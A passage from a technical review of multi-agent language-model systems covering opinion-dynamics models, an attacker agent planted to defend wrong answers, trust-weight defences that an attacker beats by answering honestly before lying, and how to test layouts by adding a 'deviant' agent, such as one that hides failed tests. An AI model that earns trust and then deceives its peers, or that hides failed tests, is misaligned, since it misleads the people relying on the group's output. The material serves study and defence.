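But the words in the naming game are interchangeable. Agents gain points just for matching, so nobody is worse off if the whole group switches words. Reporting failed tests, however, is better than hiding them even if every other agent hides them. An agent may also have instructions or training that keep favouring the intended value, while a player in the naming game is guided only by its last five games and any preference the model has between the two words. The players also give no reasons for their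 choices. Flint and colleagues say the bias they measure is internal to the game and does not directly correspond to misalignment with human values.

Some of the dynamics do carry over to opinions. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how likely agents were to choose an opinion, given how many others held it. It tested Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500. In larger groups, the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly, while the models' own bias towards one opinion tended to shrink. The values agents start with may therefore matter less in a large group than in a small one, at least for the three pairs of opinions tested.

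### Agents with a lasting anchor

The Friedkin–Johnsen model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, adds what the naming game lacks. Each agent has an anchor, which is an initial view that keeps pulling on it in every round. Abedini and colleagues use the model for language-model agents. An agent's new belief is

x(t + 1) = γs + (1 − γ)[αx(t) + (1 − α)p(t)],

where s is its anchor, x(t) its current belief and p(t) the weighted average of its peers' beliefs. The number γ is its attachment to the anchor, and α is how much of the remaining weight it gives to its own current belief.

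Suppose γ is 1/3 and α is 1/2. The agent then gives a third of the weight each to its anchor, its current belief and its peers. Once beliefs stop changing, the current belief equals the new one and drops out of the calculation. What remains is half anchor and half peers. In general, the peers' share of the final belief is

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α).

With no anchor, γ is 0 and ψ is 1. This is DeGroot averaging, in which a single committed agent eventually wins over everyone it can reach.

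#### One attacker in a star and in a complete graph

In an example with six agents, each agent trusts all the peers it reads equally. One is an attacker that always assigns a probability of 1 to a wrong answer. The other five have anchors at 0 and a ψ of 0.5.

If the attacker is the hub of a star, the other agents read nobody else, so each ends at 0.5 × 1, or 0.50. In a complete graph, the attacker is one of five peers. If the ordinary agents all end at x, then

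x = 0.5 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × x),

which gives x = 0.17. If the attacker is an outer agent in a star, the hub ends at 0.125 and the other outer agents at 0.06.

Abedini and colleagues prove that this order holds for any ψ between 0 and 1. They then tested it with six agents, ten rounds of discussion and six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The questions covered common sense and the choice of software tools. The attacker had instructions to defend a random wrong answer. Its success rate is the share of ordinary agents that went from right to wrong, counting only questions that all of them ended up answering correctly without an attacker. The rate averaged 65% when the attacker was at the hub, 33% in the complete graph and 24% when it was in an outer position.

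The model also fitted the agents' stated probabilities closely, accounting for 85% to 98% of their variation. When the researchers fitted it only to the rounds before round 8, it accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation in rounds 8 to 10. But beliefs usually settled within ten rounds, so a forecast of no change after round 7 might also have done well.

#### Why anchors change the answer

In the naming game, adding a few committed agents can change the outcome from no change to complete takeover, whereas with anchors, each additional committed agent moves the others a little further. In a large complete graph where agents trust all their peers equally, the share of committed agents that brings the others exactly halfway is (1 − ψ)/ψ. This share is 25% when ψ is 0.8 and 100% when ψ is 0.5, so in the second case no minority can bring the others halfway.

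The two models also differ in what happens after the committed agents leave. Anchored agents return to their original views, but a group that has switched to a new word will usually keep it, because each agent forgets the old word after five games. Removing a deviant agent should therefore largely undo its influence if values behave like anchored beliefs, but if they behave like conventions, a designer would also have to restore the old norm.

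### Trust weights as a defence

Abedini and colleagues tested a defence that lowers the influence of unreliable agents. The system's owner first asks every agent ten questions with known answers. An agent's trust weight is the square of its accuracy, so one that gets 80% right has a weight of 0.64. The software adds these weights to the messages that agents read and prompts the agents to follow peers with high weights rather than the majority.

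This defence worked well against an attacker that also gave wrong answers to the ten questions. An attacker that answered them correctly and started lying afterwards did better than it would have with no defence. The researchers then updated the weights during the task, using a random 20% of the questions. The table gives the attacker's success rate, averaged over the three positions.

| Model | No defence | Fixed weights, simple attacker | Fixed weights, attacker that first earns trust | Updated weights, attacker that first earns trust |
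|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Updating the weights repaired most of the damage, but for three of the five models the patient attacker still did better than a simple attacker facing no defence.

The defence would be hard to use against deviant values because it needs questions with known answers, and an agent can answer all of those correctly while putting far too much weight on public image. Such an agent would earn high trust, and its values would spread further than without the defence. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, trust weights also can't weaken an attacker at the hub of a star, because the outer agents have no other peer to trust. Giving each outer agent a second peer would fix that.

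### Why committed agents divided factual discussions

By contrast, committed agents in the simulations of *Network Topology Does Not Matter* mostly kept groups from agreeing and moved the average belief only slightly. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

The agents discussed factual claims on which the models already had views, and they stated probabilities instead of choosing between two words. An agent could therefore move part of the way and stop, as the Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts. Suppose ordinary agents have anchors at 0.30 and a ψ of 0.5, and 10% of a large, fully mixed group stays at 0.95. The ordinary agents then move only from 0.30 to 0.36, and the group remains divided.

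The update rule also differed. An agent's next belief depended only on its current belief and one peer's, with no record of earlier encounters and no points for matching. In the naming game, an agent remembers earlier encounters, so it can switch after meeting the new word several times.

The factual discussions also lasted only 30 rounds and began with a range of beliefs instead of an established consensus. Committed agents never made up more than 10% of the group. In fully mixed groups, Passaro and colleagues found median critical fractions above 10% for every model's strong words, so 10% would have been too few to overturn most of those conventions. Raising the committed share to 40% in the factual simulations would show whether those groups also have a tipping point.

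## Testing a layout before relying on it

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from under 1% to over 40%, depending on the model and the word. The best number of peers and the benefit of debate also varied between experiments. A designer therefore has to test a layout with the agents and tasks it is meant for.

The test has two parts. The first uses questions with known answers to compare the candidate layout with an independent vote, a complete graph, a ring and random peer rotation. The second adds a deviant agent to each layout and measures what the group produces.

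### A fair comparison

1. Collect questions from the real task, and keep a separate set for choosing prompts and the number of rounds.
2. Generate the first-round answers once, save them, and start every layout from them.
3. Use the same model, prompt, temperature and final vote throughout.
4. Give every layout the same number of tokens.
5. Save every message.

Li and colleagues used one saved set of first-round answers, but a single set may be unusual, so two or three are safer. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) uses a similar design, comparing five layouts with the same agents, temperature, length limit and vote, and three runs per question.

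The rule that picks the final answer needs as much care as the layout. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight of Teamwork*, had five Qwen2.5-7B agents search for formulas to fit scientific data, with 50 model calls on each of 100 problems. A one-point gain in their score means an error ten times smaller. The software applied two selection rules to the same saved formulas. When it chose the best-fitting formula from everything the agents had produced, the complete graph scored 0.10 points above independent agents, a difference that could easily be chance. When it chose only from the last round's formulas, the complete graph scored 0.75 points below independent agents.

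Layouts that make the same number of calls or produce the same number of answers can still differ in the tokens and time they use. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three agents debating for three rounds wrote about as much as nine independent agents, but they took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because they kept rereading one another's output. Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 points on school mathematics but had no clear advantage over a vote of the nine independent answers.

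*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts each message twice, once for writing it and once for reading it. In a debate, several agents may read one message, so the count should include every reader. Suppose eight agents answer a question, and the question and each answer are 200 tokens long. The first round uses 8 × 400, or 3,200 tokens. In a revision, each agent reads the question, its own last answer and its peers' answers, then writes a new one. Each revision uses 16,000 tokens in a complete graph and 8,000 in a ring. A budget of 19,200 tokens is therefore enough for the first round plus one revision in the complete graph or two in the ring, or for 48 independent answers.

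The test should also use the length limits of the real system. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, studied agents whose reading and reasoning share one limited window. With a window of W tokens, a question of q tokens, a fixed overhead of c, and n − 1 peer messages of m tokens each, an agent has

g = W − q − c − (n − 1)m

tokens left for reasoning. An independent vote matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings. The gap was largest in small windows and almost disappeared in large ones, so a test with a generous window could make debate look better than it will be in use.

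### What to record

For each question, the designer should record whether the final answer is right, how many tokens the agents used, how long the debate took, and in which round the agents became unanimous. The results should include debates that never reach agreement, because leaving them out makes a layout seem to reach agreement faster than it does.

A test should count changes from wrong to right answers separately from changes from right to wrong. In *SLMJury* (2026), debate lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B agents only slightly, from 87.81% to 87.04%, but when the agents disagreed at first, the correct one gave in to its peers in 35–40% of cases. Sorting changes by each agent's initial position also helps. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, which does this, agents kept a correct minority answer more readily than they corrected a wrong one.

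The designer should also count how often a correct minority answer disappears. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and Chen, 2026) found that the minority was right in about one in four split decisions among three different models. If none of the agents' final answers is correct, no voting rule can recover the correct answer.

Complete logs matter because a mistake may show up far from its source. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found a median of five recorded steps between the start of a failure and its first visible symptom.

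### How many questions

Two layouts that answer the same questions differ only where one is right and the other wrong. If u is the share of such questions and δ the difference in accuracy, the formula that Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives for paired tests amounts to

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (u − δ²)/δ².

The value 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the layouts differ on 10% of questions and their accuracy differs by two points, then

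N = 7.85 × (0.10 − 0.0004)/0.0004 = 1,954,

or about 2,000 questions.

With 100 questions, the layouts would differ on about ten, and a layout with a two-point advantage would win six of those ten on average. It would have to win at least nine for the difference to count as significant, which would happen less than 5% of the time. A test of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 8.5 points or more. Many published comparisons of layouts used 100 to 300 questions.

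| Accuracy difference to detect | Layouts differ on 5% of questions | On 10% | On 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,900 | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 970 | 1,950 | 3,900 |
| 4 points | 240 | 480 | 970 |

Starting every layout from the same answers should make the layouts differ on fewer questions, which also reduces the number of questions needed. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives an example from another field, where one method's gain of 3.0 points was stronger evidence than another's gain of 3.5 on the same number of questions because the first comparison had fewer disagreements. A pilot with a few hundred questions can give a rough estimate of u.

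Several things can raise the number of questions:

- **Several comparisons.** Comparing a candidate with four alternatives gives chance four opportunities. Dividing the 5% risk by four raises the requirement from about 2,000 questions to 2,800.
- **Related questions.** Kotawala examined the top ten models on a test with 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small for a test of that size to detect reliably, and six were once the calculation allowed for similarities among questions on the same subject.
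- **The wrong calculator.** For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, the correct number is 1,028. Three common tools lead to 515 if the user applies a tempting shortcut for paired data.

Running each question several times reduces the noise from random sampling. In one example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), going from one answer per question to ten lowered the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. The designer should average the runs within each question, because repeated runs of one question can't be counted as separate questions.

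### Adding a deviant agent

The designer can start from the same saved answers. For each task, the designer runs the ordinary group and a copy in which one agent has altered instructions. The tasks should require decisions that depend on the values that matter in use, such as whether to report a failed test, and the designer has to specify the intended decision in advance.

The deviant agent should be central in one run and peripheral in another. In *From Spark to Fire*, an error that began at the hub of a star reached every agent in both systems tested, while one that began at an outer agent reached 9.7% of agents in one system and 15.9% in the other. All positions in a ring or a complete graph are equivalent, so testing one is enough.

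Each position needs two versions of the test. In the brief version, the agent gets its ordinary instructions back after one round, which shows whether the other agents recover. In the lasting version, it keeps its altered instructions until the end, which shows where the other agents settle under constant influence.

Testers have to keep measuring after a brief deviation ends. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes effects that stay in the turn where they begin, effects that spread and then disappear, and effects that last to the final turn. For two of the disturbances it tested, 74% and 58% of failures appeared at least two turns later.

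Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a useful model for the procedure in *When Messages Go Wrong*, although they studied lost and damaged messages, not deviant values. Their software first checks that each planned fault reached its target, then records changes in the agents' work separately from the final result. Of 15,882 faults that arrived, 1,457 changed the work but did not stop the group from succeeding. Of the failures with complete records, 20.7% showed no immediate sign of trouble. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found the same mismatch in both directions. A test therefore needs to measure time of arrival and final outputs separately.

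A test with one deviant agent can't show how a group handles a fault that all its members share. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) put factual errors into six kinds of agent group. Average accuracy fell by 2–4 points when one agent received the error and by 16–27 points when all agents received it in their shared input.

### A worked example

Suppose a designer wants to use a star with eight agents. All the numbers in the next two tables are invented. The team answered 2,000 questions with a budget of 19,200 tokens per question, using the text lengths from the earlier calculation. A majority vote of the eight saved first answers was right on 1,500 questions. The vote was wrong on another 240 questions that at least one agent got right.

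| Invented results | Independent vote | Complete graph | Ring | Random rotation | Star (candidate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tokens per question | 19,200 | 19,200 | 19,200 | 19,200 | 18,400 |
| Seconds per question | 7 | 15 | 21 | 21 | 22 |
| Accuracy | 76.2% | 75.5% | 76.7% | 76.9% | 77.9% |
| Wrong first votes corrected | 52 | 70 | 82 | 88 | 112 |
| Right first votes spoiled | 28 | 60 | 48 | 50 | 54 |
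| Correct minorities lost, of 240 | 0 | 150 | 96 | 110 | 118 |
| The eight agents unanimous at the end | 31% | 72% | 55% | 63% | 70% |

The designer also tested 300 yes-or-no decisions about values, with six revisions to give slow effects time to appear. Without a deviant agent, the agents made the wrong decision 2% of the time in every layout.

| Invented results: layout and deviant's position | Wrong decisions, brief deviation | Wrong decisions, lasting deviation | Round by which half the other agents had shifted, lasting deviation |
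|---|---|---|---|
| Independent vote | 2% | 3% | Never |
| Complete graph, any position | 3% | 14% | 1 |
| Ring, any position | 3% | 13% | 4 |
| Random rotation, any position | 3% | 14% | 2 |
| Star, outer agent | 2% | 6% | Never |
| Star, hub | 5% | 46% | 1 |

The star has the highest accuracy, 1.7 points above the independent vote. Suppose the two differ on 200 questions, with the star right on 117 and the vote right on 83. The 95% interval for the star's lead is then 0.3 to 3.1 points, and the p-value is 0.016, slightly above the stricter limit of 0.0125 for four comparisons. The ring and random rotation are too close to the vote in accuracy to tell apart from it.

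A lasting deviation appears three rounds later in the ring than in the complete graph, but the ring ends with almost as many wrong decisions. A designer who measured only when the deviation appeared would think the ring was much safer.

If this team makes decisions about values, the independent vote is the best choice. It may be 1.7 points less accurate, but it takes a third of the time and a deviant agent barely affects it. If the team only answers factual questions and the designer can check the hub's work, the star may be worth testing again on new questions.

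### Predicting the result from the graph

A formula that could rank layouts in advance would save most of this work. Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, propose one based on the successor representation, a tool from reinforcement learning. P is a table of who reads whom, in which each agent divides a weight of 1 equally among the agents it reads. The successor representation adds up influence along routes of every length and gives less weight to longer ones:

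M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and γ is 0.9. They take three numbers from M:

- The spectral radius is the size of its largest eigenvalue, and should predict how errors grow.
- The spectral gap is the difference in size between its two largest eigenvalues, and should predict how fast agents agree.
- The condition number is the ratio between the most and the least that M can stretch a list of numbers, and should predict how strongly a disturbance changes the result.

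They tested these predictions on a chain, a star and a mesh (here, a complete graph of four agents). In each of 100 trials per layout, Qwen2.5-7B agents updated a small record over 12 steps.

| Layout | Spectral radius | Total error | Spectral gap | Trend in disagreement | Condition number | Effect of a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 2,094 | 0 | +0.27 | 9.95 | 238 |
| Mesh | 10 | 1,241 | 9.23 | −1.66 | 13.00 | 247 |
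| Star | 10 | 1,184 | 9.00 | −3.44 | 28.61 | 444 |

The condition number ranked the layouts correctly, with a rank correlation of 1.0. The spectral gap had a correlation of 0.5. The spectral radius had a correlation of −1.0, the opposite of what the theory predicted. Parks and Alharthi attribute this reversal to noise, because a chain passes on every small mistake, while the star and mesh combine several answers at each step. They propose a corrected formula and report that it gives the right order. However, it multiplies the spectral radius by 1 for the chain and by about 0.5 for the star and mesh, which gives 1 for the chain and about 5 for the other two. The formula therefore still predicts the smallest error for the chain, which had the largest.

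Each correlation is computed from only three layouts. Three layouts have six possible orders, so a useless formula would get the order right one time in six. The perfect score also depends on the chain's 238 being lower than the mesh's 247, a gap of about a third of its standard error. If the two were reversed, the correlation would be 0.5. The −1.0 ignores the tie between the star and the mesh, which have the same spectral radius. The usual correction for ties gives −0.87. Parks and Alharthi themselves warn that three ranks have essentially no statistical power.

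The layouts also used different amounts of computation: the chain ran one agent per step and the star ran five. The spectral radius is 10 for every layout in which each agent reads at least one other, so a designer can't use it to tell a ring from a complete graph. With eight agents, the condition number is 19.0 for the ring and 11.3 for the complete graph, which predicts that disturbances will affect the ring more. A designer could test that prediction but shouldn't choose a layout because of it.

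Yu and colleagues' method, REPA, measures the agents as well as the graph. It compares runs with and without an injected error, estimates how much of the error each agent passes on, and combines these estimates along the connections. Across three Qwen models, its predictions of how strongly groups would respond had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured responses, compared with 0.47 for a direct estimate that ignored the steps in between. REPA was only slightly better than the direct estimate at predicting the size of the responses. It can't replace a test of a new layout, because it needs about 100 measurements per agent and Yu and colleagues fitted it separately to each kind of group.

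### Finding the fault afterwards

When a test goes badly, the layout may help explain why. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu and colleagues present MAScope, which infers a group's layout from its logs. It then gives a language model the logs, the layout and the usual rates of 14 kinds of failure in that layout, and prompts the model to identify which failures occurred.

The data consist of 2,220 logs: 851 from ordinary runs, 961 with injected faults, and 408 from one program that ran four layouts. MAScope identified the layout correctly in 93.8% of the ordinary logs and 76.5% of those from the single program, where guessing would give 25%. A designer testing a known layout can skip this identification step.

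Diagnosis was much less accurate. Liu and colleagues used macro-F1, which combines missed failures and false alarms into a score from 0 to 1 and averages it over the 14 kinds of failure. On the ordinary logs, information about the layout raised the score of a small model, gpt-mini, from 0.173 to 0.350. When MAScope inferred the layout, the score was 0.346. The larger gpt-5.4's score rose from 0.372 to 0.399.

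Even these gains may not come from the layout. Each of the three software systems behind the ordinary logs used only one layout, so naming the layout also identified the system and its typical failures. On the logs with injected faults, the small model improved only from 0.304 to 0.321. The 408 logs from the single program could help show whether the layout or the system explains the gains. Liu and colleagues report that each layout's typical failures were broadly similar in those logs, but they give no diagnosis scores for the logs.

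Finding the responsible agent is also difficult. The best method in *Who Broke the System?* (2026) identified it with an average accuracy above 50%. REPA found a deliberately disabled agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose output had changed most. A designer can use these tools to decide which logs to read first, but should confirm a diagnosis by correcting the suspected agent and rerunning the task.

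### Signs that a test misleads

- **The test counts agreement as correctness.** *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) records the rounds and tokens that groups need to reduce their disagreement. Those numbers describe only the cost of agreeing. In the invented results, the complete graph was the most often unanimous and the least accurate.
- **A few questions produce most of the gain.** When Shi and colleagues divided 50 calls among ten independent searches instead of giving them all to one, the average score rose by 0.70 but the median gain was only 0.11.
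- **The designer treats an unclear difference as no difference.** In the same experiments, the 95% interval for the complete graph's advantage over independent agents ran from −0.08 to 0.34, which leaves room for a small loss or a substantial gain.
- **The deviant agent has no effect anywhere.** It may have ignored its altered instructions, or its messages may never have reached the other agents.
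- **The same questions chose the layout and measured it.** The best of five layouts will usually look better than it is, because luck helped it to win.
- **The deployed system uses another model.** A new model can change where a group ends up more than a new layout does, so an upgrade calls for a new test.
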